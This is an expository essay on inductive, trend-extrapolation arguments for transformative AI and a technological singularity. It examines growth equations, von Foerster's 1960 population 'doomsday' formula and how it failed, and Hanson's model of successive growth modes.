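# Inductive arguments for transformative AI and the case for a technological singularity

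## What the arguments claim, and how a trend is extended

Inductive arguments for transformative artificial intelligence (AI) are predictions about AI's future based on past accelerations. The world economy grows far faster now than it did in antiquity, and people who use these arguments extrapolate that acceleration, usually with AI as the most likely cause of the next increase in growth. A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The case for it rests more often on a mechanism, machines that can design better machines, than on past trends.

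This kind of extrapolation predates the computer. According to Fisher and Severini's *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction in 1904, and later predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025. The mathematicians John von Neumann, in the 1950s, and I. J. Good, in the 1960s, gave the idea of a singularity its modern form. Since the 1990s, economists have fitted growth equations to estimates of population and output that go back as far as a million years.

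### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (now called Coefficient Giving) that funds work on AI risk and employed several of the forecasters in this field. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings on a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A longer version of the definition gives three ways for AI to qualify. AI systems might be able to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. They might perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself drive the transition.

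An AI system could count as transformative if it sped up a few important sciences, even if it had no feelings and was useless at everything else. Such a system would fall well short of artificial general intelligence (a machine able to perform any intellectual task a human can) and further short of superintelligence (a machine that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field).

Open Philanthropy found that most readers took the definition of transformative AI to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business literature, which is usually a much smaller change. On six measures of human empowerment and well-being, the shift that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. The confusion has persisted. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) points out that some writers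 use the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for something more drastic.

Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher, set the threshold for transformative AI at a tenfold rise in the growth rate of gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year). The growth rate rose by about that much over the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to 1% after 1850. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra described a world economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25, growing about 20–30% a year. Filan objected that a definition by impact leaves open what the program would look like or do. Cotra agreed but defended the definition, saying that it isolates what is worth worrying about and avoids arguments over whether a machine can love.

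The related term "explosive growth" is defined without reference to AI. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses it for growth of GWP above 30% a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also requires output to exceed its highest previous level by 30%, which excludes a rebound from a catastrophe.

### The senses of "singularity"

Writers use "singularity" less precisely. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings, and writers routinely combine several of them. Three are the most common, and Yudkowsky (2007) distinguishes a modest and a strong version of each.

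Accelerating change is the claim that technology helps produce better technology, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster 500 years ago than 5,000 years ago. The strong version claims that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when particular inventions, including AI, will arrive.

A horizon of prediction is a limit on what people can foresee. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge describes a point at which people must discard their old models because minds greater than human would be shaping events. On a strong reading, the future after that point is wholly unpredictable, because a person would have to be as clever as a superhuman mind to work out what it would do.

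In 1965, Good described an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which machines design more intelligent machines. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

The strong versions of these arguments conflict, although the modest versions support one another. For example, someone who extends the historical trend in computer chips to describe the year 2099 assumes that the future stays predictable and that superhuman machines would not change the pace of the trend.

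"Singularity" also has a mathematical sense, in which a quantity in a formula becomes infinite at a finite date. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who expect this to happen in the world. But the shared word makes the senses easy to confuse, and some critics have dismissed every kind of singularity, arguing that infinite quantities are unphysical.

Change could accelerate without the other claims being true. For example, world growth could rise from 3% to 6% a year over the next half-century without any superhuman machines, and people could watch it happen and plan for it. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts both acceleration and the eventual arrival of superintelligence, but denies that the result would be a break in history any more important than earlier steps in complexity. Sandberg also describes the reverse case, an upheaval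 without acceleration, in which machine ability rises at a steady rate from a low start and eventually passes a fixed human level.

Data on past growth can support a forecast of faster growth, but they contain no example of a machine designing its successor, so the case for an intelligence explosion needs a different kind of argument.

### From past cases to the next one

An inductive argument moves from observed cases to an unobserved one. Henderson gives the simplest form in *The Problem of Induction*: every A seen so far was a B, so the next A will be a B. David Hume's example was bread, which people expect to nourish them because it has done so before. This inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and Hume argued that no reasoning can establish that assumption. He held that logic cannot prove it, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction,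 and that any argument from experience already assumes it.

The argument from economic history runs roughly as follows: twice in 10,000 years a new way of producing things has multiplied the growth rate of the human economy; AI would be another new way of producing things; so AI will multiply the growth rate again. Induction is a more practical worry here than in Hume's example of expecting bread to nourish us because it always has. Even someone untroubled by Hume can doubt that the third case is of the same kind as the first two.

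That doubt matters more for arguments with stronger conclusions. Karnofsky concludes only that a third such transition should not be dismissed as impossible, since two are on record, one of them within the last 300 years or so. Davidson's "ignorance story" is similar: growth has risen a great deal in the past and nobody fully understands why, so nobody should rule out another rise. Neither argument gives a date or much of a probability. Forecasts that give a date require the regularity to hold in detail.

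Forecasters call this way of reasoning the outside view. It relies on the record of similar cases, whereas an inside view relies on the particulars of the case at hand. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people forecast better when they supplement the inside view with the outside one. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applies this advice to the world economy. Roodman's inside view is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because United Nations projections show population growth slowing, poor countries will finish catching up, and American output per person has grown at a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. For the outside view, Roodman fits a curve to 12,000 years of gross world product.

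Expecting another century of steady American growth is also reasoning from past cases, as the long-run forecaster does, but from a different set of cases. Choosing which set to use is called the reference class problem. An actuary estimating the life expectancy of a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one figure for 60-year-olds, another for smokers and a third for runners, and the answer depends on which is used. Davidson compares two reference classes for growth. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, which points to more of the same. World output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400, and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. Each tenfold step took far less time than the one before, which points to 30% within decades. Davidson relies more on the first record for the near future, because its data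 are recent and good, and gives the second more weight as the forecast lengthens. This is a sensible compromise, but the weights are a matter of judgement and can't be derived from either record.

Even once the cases are chosen, more than one rule can fit them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone first examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2050 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same emeralds support the prediction that one first examined in 2051 will be green and the prediction that it will be blue. Goodman concluded that the logical form of the two rules does not distinguish the good one from the bad. On his account, the difference is that people have successfully used "green" in predictions many times and have never done so with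 "grue".

The problem also arises in growth data, without any invented words. Between 1400 and the early twentieth century, the growth rate rose from 0.3% to 3%. Both "multiply by ten" and "add 2.7 percentage points" fit this rise, but the first gives 30% for the next step and the second gives a little under 6%. Only 30% would be transformative by Cotra's standard. Goodman's own test favours a constant growth rate instead, because economists have projected it far more often than any alternative. But they formed that habit during the one short period with good statistics.

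### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

One equation, in the notation of Roodman's paper, covers both the steady and the accelerating curves:

growth rate = s·y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant that scales the growth rate, and the exponent B, the scale effect, measures how strongly that rate depends on size. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^B. If B is zero, the economy grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate. If B is above zero, the percentage rate rises as the economy gets bigger, and growth is hyperbolic.

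Intuitively, B might be positive because more people and more resources produce more ideas, and everyone can use each idea. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, compares people with viruses. A person can share a useful idea with people on the other side of the world, but a virus particle cannot pass a useful mutation to particles there.

To solve the equation, look at y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. When B is positive, the growth rule makes this quantity fall in a straight line over time t from its starting value:

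y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

y^(−B) falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B). Because y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite, this date is the finite-time singularity.

With today's output set at 1 and s at 0.02, growth starts at 2% a year (compounded continuously) for any value of B. The middle row uses B = 0.55, Roodman's estimate from world output since 10,000 BCE.

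| Scale effect B | Years until output doubles | Years until it quadruples | Years until growth reaches 30% | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 69 | never | never |
| 0.55 | 29 | 48 | 85 | 91 |
| 1 | 25 | 37.5 | 47 | 50 |

With B = 1, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit within 50 years. The 91 years in the middle row are an illustration, not Roodman's forecast. His forecast is much sooner because the fitted curve implies faster growth today than the world actually has.

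On a hyperbolic curve, the growth rate equals 1 divided by B times the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. If B = 1, growth is 4% a year with 25 years left, 10% with ten years left, and 100% with one year left. Many countries have grown at 4% a year. Because most of the acceleration comes at the very end, someone who lived through the first half of the curve would have trouble telling it from an exponential curve with a few decades of unusually fast growth.

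Steady growth is a special case that requires B to be exactly zero. If B is positive, however small, the projection reaches infinity at a finite date (5,000 years away for B = 0.01). If B is negative, growth slows forever. Roodman takes this as a reason to find steady growth more puzzling than acceleration, since theory explains acceleration easily but gets constant growth mostly by assuming it.

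The infinity is a feature of the formula. Sandberg cites the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who regard such singularities as idealisations that in practice foreshadow a change of regime. On that reading, a hyperbolic curve can describe the approach to the singularity well without predicting what follows. Either a collapse or a boom could end the trend, and the curve doesn't indicate which.

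Growth can also slow as it nears an upper limit. On the standard S-curve, or logistic curve, the growth rate is proportional to the room left below that limit. The curve is nearly exponential early on, climbs fastest at half the limit, and then flattens. For example, a quantity that would grow at 2% a year without a limit, but whose limit is 100 times its present size, grows 1.99-fold in 35 years. Pure exponential growth would give 2.01, a gap too small to detect in any historical data set. After a century, logistic growth gives 6.9 and exponential growth 7.4. After three centuries, they give 80 and 403.

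This is the source of a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who sees exponential progress in technology as a whole, and the forecaster Theodore Modis, who sees the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil has said that they differ only over how long the levelling-off will take. One of Modis's own forecasts shows how hard it is to estimate a ceiling before growth reaches it. Fisher and Severini describe an S-curve that he fitted to internet adoption in the early 2000s, which levelled off at about 72% of people. In the United States the figure has since passed 90%. A ceiling for technology as a whole is even harder to estimate because, unlike a percentage of people, it has no known maximum.

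ThatsMaths' *A Simple Growth Function* (2013) derives all three outcomes from one formula, N = exp[t/(1 + γt)], by changing γ. Growth is exponential at γ = 0, levels off at γ = 1, and becomes infinite at time 1 when γ = −1. The three curves are at 1.11, 1.10 and 1.12 at time 0.1, and at 2.5, 1.6 and about 8,100 by time 0.9. Someone who had only the early points, with ordinary errors in them, could defend any of the three curves.

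### What to ask of an extrapolation

Since a good fit proves so little, the weight of each historical argument depends on other things, including what the data measure. Different arguments have used population, total output, output per person or computing power per dollar as the quantity that accelerates. These do not move together. The growth rate of world population has halved since 1968, while growth in total output has slowed much less. The economist Anton Korinek began a review of Davidson's work by asking "growth in what?" In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek observes that people defined gross product from a human point of view. It may be a poor measure of an economy in which machines do most of the producing and use up much of the product.

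The number of independent cases matters as much as the number of data points. A series of world output may have dozens of entries, but they aren't independent, because they all describe one planet and output in 1950 depended on output in 1900. An argument from great transitions rests on two cases, or three if the emergence of humans is counted.

A known mechanism can make up for a shortage of cases, because it tells the forecaster which differences between past and future are important. Davidson suggests that for most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke around 1880, as richer families began to have fewer children, and growth soon stopped accelerating. If this is right, the forecaster doesn't have to choose between the last 150 years and the 10,000 before them as reference classes, because both show the same process, which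 lost the link from output to population. The question is then whether AI could stand in for the missing people. Even with this mechanism, the forecast extends well beyond anything observed. *Explosive growth from AI automation* puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and warns against confidence partly because the models are untested in that range.

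Researchers can check some past forecasts against what happened. They can also run a backtest, which fits the model to data up to some past date and compares its forecast with what followed. Fitting 12,000 years of history after the fact is much easier than predicting the next 50 years. Few forecasts of this kind have been precise enough to be proved clearly wrong. One exception is a 1960 extrapolation of world population, in which the population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026.

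## The 1960 "doomsday equation" for world population

The Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois made that extrapolation. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and followed it to the date at which it became infinite. The curve stayed close to the real population for about thirty years after publication, then the two diverged very quickly.

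### Why a larger population might grow faster

Biologists often assume that crowding slows population growth. A population's growth rate is its birth rate minus its death rate, which the three authors called "productivity". When fruit flies multiply in a milk bottle, they compete for the same food, so productivity falls and the population levels off along an S-curve.

Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate. Creatures that communicate poorly have to compete, and one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions instead, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be more versatile, so each additional person could make hazards less dangerous and living conditions better for everyone. The authors pointed to the growth of cities and of mass communication as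 signs of this. On their hypothesis, productivity rises with numbers:

growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

Here N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants to estimate from data. Roodman later applied the same growth rule to world output, with y in place of N and the scale effect B in place of 1/k. The 1960 authors offered the rule tentatively, and their main evidence was how well the resulting curve fitted history.

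### The fitted curve

The solution of that equation is

N = K/τ^k

where τ is the number of years left until the singularity, which the authors called "doomsday", and K is a constant that sets the scale. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. They then chose the three constants that made the squared errors as small as possible. Doomsday came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years, K at 1.79 × 10^11, and k at 0.990, give or take 0.009. The typical error was about 7%.

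The decimal .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), calls the exact day a joke and points to the margin of error, which runs from 2021 to 2032.

Because k is so close to 1, the formula makes world population roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Each doubling therefore takes about half of the remaining time. For N to double, τ^k has to halve, so τ has to shrink to τ/2^(1/k). With k = 0.990, that is 49.7% of τ, so the doubling uses up the other 50.3%. The published figure of 44.5% does not follow from the paper's equation. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would take 34 years, the one after it 17, and the one after that about 8.

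Von Foerster and his colleagues also ran the curve backwards, for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a single person 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They expected such inconsistencies because the assumption that people communicate loses its meaning that far back, but they made no similar allowance for the future end of the curve.

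### The formula's record after 1960

With the published constants, the formula gives these values for the start of each year:

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Measured population (billions) | Growth rate by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 14% |

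For three decades the world had slightly more people than the formula gave. *Science*, which had published the original paper, carried two follow-up pieces on this, "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Umpleby lists both in *Papers on World Population*. The actual population fell below the formula's figure around 1993.

The failure appears much earlier in the growth rate. The real rate peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year and then declined, while the formula's rate kept climbing and overtook it in the mid-1970s. The real population was above the formula's figure by then, so the formula's total took almost two more decades to catch up. The 1987 headline was therefore correct about the total, but the growth rate had been falling for about twenty years, and the formula no longer described how the population was changing. A backtest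 that compares only totals can miss a change in the growth rate for a long time.

World population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and was growing at a little under 1% a year, which makes it about 8.3 billion on 13 November 2026. Shendruk calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) that, under the formula, it would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is less time than a pregnancy takes. The margin of error allows another five years or so, but actual growth is far too slow for the extra time to matter.

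### Whether the good fit was evidence

Von Foerster and colleagues supported their date with what looks like a backtest. They said that with their equation and the population evidence available at the time, Charlemagne would have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about ten years.

This is weaker support than it sounds. The paper does not print the calculations, and it assumes that each ruler already had the right equation, when the choice of equation was what was in doubt. The errors are also large. Charlemagne's error of 300 years and Elizabeth's of 110 were each about a quarter of the time then remaining until doomsday.

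On a hyperbolic curve with k = 1, the growth rate alone determines the number of years left until doomsday, so each ruler's forecast is in effect an estimate of how fast the population was growing at the time. The forecasts agree as long as the growth rate keeps rising as the curve requires, but they give no information about whether it will continue to. The same rule gives a doomsday around 2018 if applied in the late 1960s, and one more than a century away if applied today. The date recedes further as growth slows.

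The fit also did not settle the date, even for someone who accepted the equation. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online explainer with an adjustable version of the model, shows that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 also matches the data reasonably well. The published margin of five and a half years covers the scatter of the estimates around one curve but not the possibility that the curve is wrong, which turned out to be by far the larger risk.

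It is unclear how far von Foerster and his co-authors believed their own forecast. The paper's subtitle is conditional: population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown". In 1962 they answered critics in a reply titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection here shows what would follow from an assumption, while making a forecast also means claiming that the assumption will hold. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. Rocha says its larger point was that induction from past data fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, went through von Foerster's archived papers and found his intentions harder to pin down. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and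 never broke character in public. He wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter before learning that the letter was a joke.

The paper's one plain forecast, made "with considerable confidence", was that technology would keep pace with the need for food for at least three more generations. Population has since more than doubled without the mass famine that many people feared in the 1960s. The paper was right that hunger would not stop the curve, but it did not predict that people might stop it themselves by having fewer children.

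### The demographic transition

In the demographic transition, death rates fall first and birth rates fall later, as countries become richer and healthier. Population grows fastest between the two declines. By 1960, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies had cut death rates in much of the world, while birth rates were still high.

The paper's equation treats births minus deaths as a single number that can rise forever. During the first half of the transition it does rise, because fewer people die young. Once most children survive, growth can keep speeding up only if families have more and more children, and richer families have had fewer. According to Cohen in Gibbs, von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have smaller families. The shift to smaller families began in the richer countries, where Davidson dates the break to around 1880, and spread to most of the world after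 1960. According to Nater (2026), in *Experts*, two-thirds of people now live in countries where fertility is below 2.1 births per woman, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run.

Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed something similar as a deliberate policy, a control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the population steady. They calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or just over two children per family. They thought this would be extraordinarily difficult and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on large families as possible means. The global birth rate is now about half its 1960 level, as Shendruk notes, and no world authority brought that about. The population is still growing because people live longer and the large generations born earlier are still having children.

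So population growth slowed because greater wealth no longer led to more people, not because food or land ran short. More people may still have led to more ideas and more wealth. The fitted equation had no separate term for the effect of wealth on population, and nothing in its first nineteen centuries of data would have shown that this effect could change.

### One curve or several

Better data also cast doubt on whether a single hyperbola describes the past. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) repeated the analysis with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If growth is hyperbolic with k = 1, a plot of 1/N against time is a straight line that falls to zero.

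The data follow such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, and the line reaches zero in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE the population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then accelerated gently until the end of the seventeenth century, when the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled within a short time. On their own, the data from before 1700 fit a curve that becomes infinite in 3130.

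This undercuts the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. For the year 1, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, and Yakovenko's curve, fitted to modern estimates, gives about 190 million. A hyperbola with k = 1 that passes through 190 million in the year 1 and 580 million in 1693 reaches infinity around 2500. With those figures, a forecaster of Elizabeth's time would have missed the 1960 formula's date by nearly five centuries. The apparent early agreement therefore depended heavily on which population estimates the formula was fitted to. This calculation doesn't prove that the true date was 2500, because the early estimates are rough, as they are in the longer population series that the economist Michael Kremer used in the 1990s.

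Yakovenko attributes the switch around 1700 to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels, because atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000. That proportionality would also appear if a growing population simply burned more fuel. In Yakovenko's model, population and fuel use each increase the other.

The same paper uses a formula from physics to bend the line for 1/N away from zero, so that the population peaks instead of becoming infinite. The fit puts the peak at 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. That peak already looks too low, since the population has probably passed 8.23 billion and is still growing. Bradshaw (2026) fits a different equation to the slowdown and gets a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Forecasters who agree that hyperbolic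 growth is over still differ by decades and billions of people about what comes next, because the rising part of the curve is weak evidence for how it will end.

### Could AI restore the broken link?

In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander drew a conclusion about AI from this history, crediting most of the good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Like Davidson's, his account relies on a loop in which people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and output supports more people. The world economy's doubling time had also been shrinking for thousands of years, and it stopped shrinking around when population growth peaked. On this reading, the world was heading for an economic singularity in the early twenty-first century until birth rates fell. Machines such as tractors replaced some of the missing workers, but they could not come up with new ideas.

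AI could change this, because a richer society would build more AI systems, which would do more research and make the society richer still. This feedback would occur even if the systems were not much cleverer than people, as long as the computing power devoted to research kept rising with wealth.

In Yakovenko's paper, population grows at a rate proportional to the level of technology, and technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Together, these two equations produce hyperbolic growth. If population stops growing, technology grows only exponentially. If machines can do research and money can buy them, the number of researchers rises with technology again and hyperbolic growth resumes.

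The second equation fits the recent record poorly. Population has risen from 3 billion in 1960 to about 8.3 billion, so technology should be advancing nearly three times as fast as it was then, but it does not appear to be. Output per person in the richest countries has kept growing at close to its long-run rate of 2% a year, even though the share of people working as researchers has risen. The link from people to ideas must have weakened too, though Alexander mostly blames the other link, from wealth to people. A likely reason, which Alexander mentions, is that the easy discoveries come first. But if each discovery takes more research than the last, an ever-growing supply of artificial researchers might produce only steady growth. The outcome depends on how quickly research gets harder, which economists' models of AI and growth have to include explicitly.

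The timing of the economic break is also less certain than that of the demographic one. Alexander plotted doubling times against the number of years before 2020, on a logarithmic scale that spreads the last few decades across much of the graph. When a reader redrew it with 2050 or 2100 as the reference year, the latest points bunched together and a straight line passed close to nearly all of them. The peak in population growth doesn't depend on the reference year, because it is visible in the annual rates.

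A 2026 study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found that lower birth rates have not reduced gross domestic product, Straus reports in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. This counts against the fear that a country with fewer young workers must become poorer, though the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative cautions that responses to ageing may differ in the age of AI. The finding is a weaker test of Alexander's loop, because a country with few births can use ideas from elsewhere, and a missing child would not have become a researcher for about 25 years.

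AI would remove one limit that population growth has always faced, because a person takes two decades or more to raise and train, while a trained program can be copied very quickly. Copies still need chips and electricity, though, and someone has to keep choosing to pay for them. Parents could choose whether to turn rising incomes into larger families, and after thousands of years of doing so, they stopped. Alexander's loop depends on companies and governments continuing to put their rising incomes into research by machines, and the population record gives no reason to take that for granted.

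## Hanson's sequence of growth modes: hunting, farming, industry

Yakovenko's finding that several curves describe population history better than one has a precedent in economics. In the late 1990s Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed that the world economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time, then switches to a much faster steady rate, rather than accelerating continuously. He calls each steady period a growth mode and counts only two or three switches so far. If the next switch resembles the earlier ones, the economy will go from doubling every couple of decades to doubling every few weeks, possibly within this century.

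### Fitting two million years of output

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this idea to estimates of world product. The May 2000 version, one of several revisions, uses 54 estimates covering two million years. Most came from the economist Brad De Long, who had estimated past output from population by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per person. Hanson kept De Long's figures from 10,000 BCE onwards and replaced the earlier ones with two newer population estimates, about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE, so two points represent more than 99% of the period.

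Hanson's simpler model treats world product as a sum of exponentials, with each mode as a separate economy that grows at its own constant rate. A fast-growing economy that starts out tiny has little visible effect for a long time, then overtakes the rest. The best fit needed four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three of them correspond to hunting, farming and industry, but Hanson found no natural meaning for the 58-year term, which seemed to be there only because a plain sum made the switch from farming to industry too abrupt.

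He therefore tried a more flexible way to combine an old mode x with a new mode y, which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is the plain sum. For any positive a, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, and the new mode's weight is y^a/(x^a + y^a). A large a makes that weight jump from near zero to near one as y overtakes x, while a small a spreads the change over many doublings. Hanson interprets an a above 1 as a sign that the modes are substitutes, and an a below 1 as a sign that they are complements. The fit gave a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It gave a = 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and farms used industrial technology.

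Hanson prefers this version, which needs only three economic modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became the larger part | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth it brought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | unknown | about 16 doublings |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 7.3 doublings (about 150-fold) | 8.9 doublings (480-fold) |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.9 doublings (250-fold) | 7.6 doublings (190-fold) |
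| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 7.2 doublings (140-fold) | over 9.2 doublings (590-fold) by 2000 |

Hanson's fitted curve implies that the world economy would double every 6.3 years once the transition to industry was over. The economy has never doubled that quickly. In 2000, Hanson took the actual doubling time to be about 15 years, and explained the difference by saying that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition.

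The brain-size row measures biological rather than economic growth. In the fossil record, the mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain volume relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest brains doubled about every 34 million years. Hanson included this as the mode before human economies because, he argued, those economies could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a human-sized brain.

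### From past modes to the next one

Hanson forecasts the next transition from two quantities, both measured in doublings: how much faster each new mode grows than the last, and how much output grows while a mode lasts. He assumes that the values at each transition are new draws from the same distributions, so the few past values serve as samples of what the next ones might be.

Output doubled every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry, which is 909/6.3 = 144 times faster. If the next growth mode is faster than industry by the same factor, output would double every 6.3/144 = 0.044 years, or 2.3 weeks. Using the speedup from hunting to farming instead gives 1.3 weeks, and using the speedup from brain growth to hunting gives 2.1 weeks. At 2.3 weeks per doubling, output would grow several million-fold in a year.

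The date is much less certain, because it depends on how one counts growth within a mode. By 2000, output had already doubled more times under industry than it did under hunting or farming. If industry had lasted for 7.6 doublings, as farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976. If it had lasted for 8.9, as hunting did, the next mode would have arrived in 1996. Only the 16 doublings of brain size put the date after 2000, in 2072.

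Hanson's other method counts industry's doublings only from 2020, when industry became the larger part of the economy. Farming led for about 6,900 years, or 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. The same number of industry's 6.3-year doublings takes 48 years, which points to 2067 or 2068. Hanson gives 2067 from farming, 2075 from hunting and 2120 from brain size. He offers no evidence for preferring this method to the other, which had already produced two failed dates. If we take both methods seriously, we can infer little about timing from the model.

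The forecast also depends on which of the two fits is used. In the sum of four exponentials, the odd 58-year term counts as a separate mode, and the speed-ups on either side of it are small. The same reasoning then gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The two models describe the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but one allows a next mode about a hundred times slower than the other does.

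Hanson also worked out how the switch might look to people living through it. In his example, the new mode has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6% (from 4% a year to 4.24%, for example). The year before, the increase would have been less than 0.4%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040.

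Hanson's forecast changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message from June 1998, Hanson (1998) expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner*, from the same month, Hanson (1998) used a different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment capital, and put the change roughly a century and a half away. In the May 2000 paper, he gave the doubling time in weeks. In a later abstract, apparently from the October 2000 revision, he gave it in days but wrote that the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode. The change of unit may not reflect a new estimate, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days, but the wording is more cautious.

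Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* (2025) draws a much milder conclusion from the same three eras. It puts annual growth below 0.01% in the stone age, under 1% in the farming era, and between 1% and 10% since industrialization. The next step would be double-digit growth, with a doubling time measured in years, and the essay names AI as the best candidate to cause it. The difference from Hanson's conclusion comes mostly from rounding. His hunting mode grew at about 0.0003% a year, so rounding it to "below 0.01%" leaves out most of the 250-fold increase from hunting to farming.

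### The record of the forecasts

Hanson ran one backtest, fitting both models to the data up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the next hundred years. World product grew 37-fold over the twentieth century. The sum of exponentials forecast a 35-fold rise. The CES model, which he prefers, forecast only a 22-fold rise because it placed the midpoint of the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's final doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years it gave with the full data. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth rates more reliably than dates. But the similar doubling times show only that the model's two fits agree, since nobody has yet observed growth that fast.

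Industry was also well under way by 1900, so the backtest doesn't test whether the rule can predict an unknown mode from known ones. A better test is to apply Hanson's rule one transition earlier, as a forecaster in 1700 might have done with the fitted figures for only hunting and farming. Growth was 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, so the next mode should double output every 909/246 = 3.7 years. If farming also lasted for hunting's 8.9 doublings, the new mode would take over around the year 3200. The forecaster would have been right to expect a drastic acceleration, which almost nobody in 1700 did. But the predicted date would have been more than a thousand years too late, and the predicted growth rate about five times too high compared with growth since 1961.

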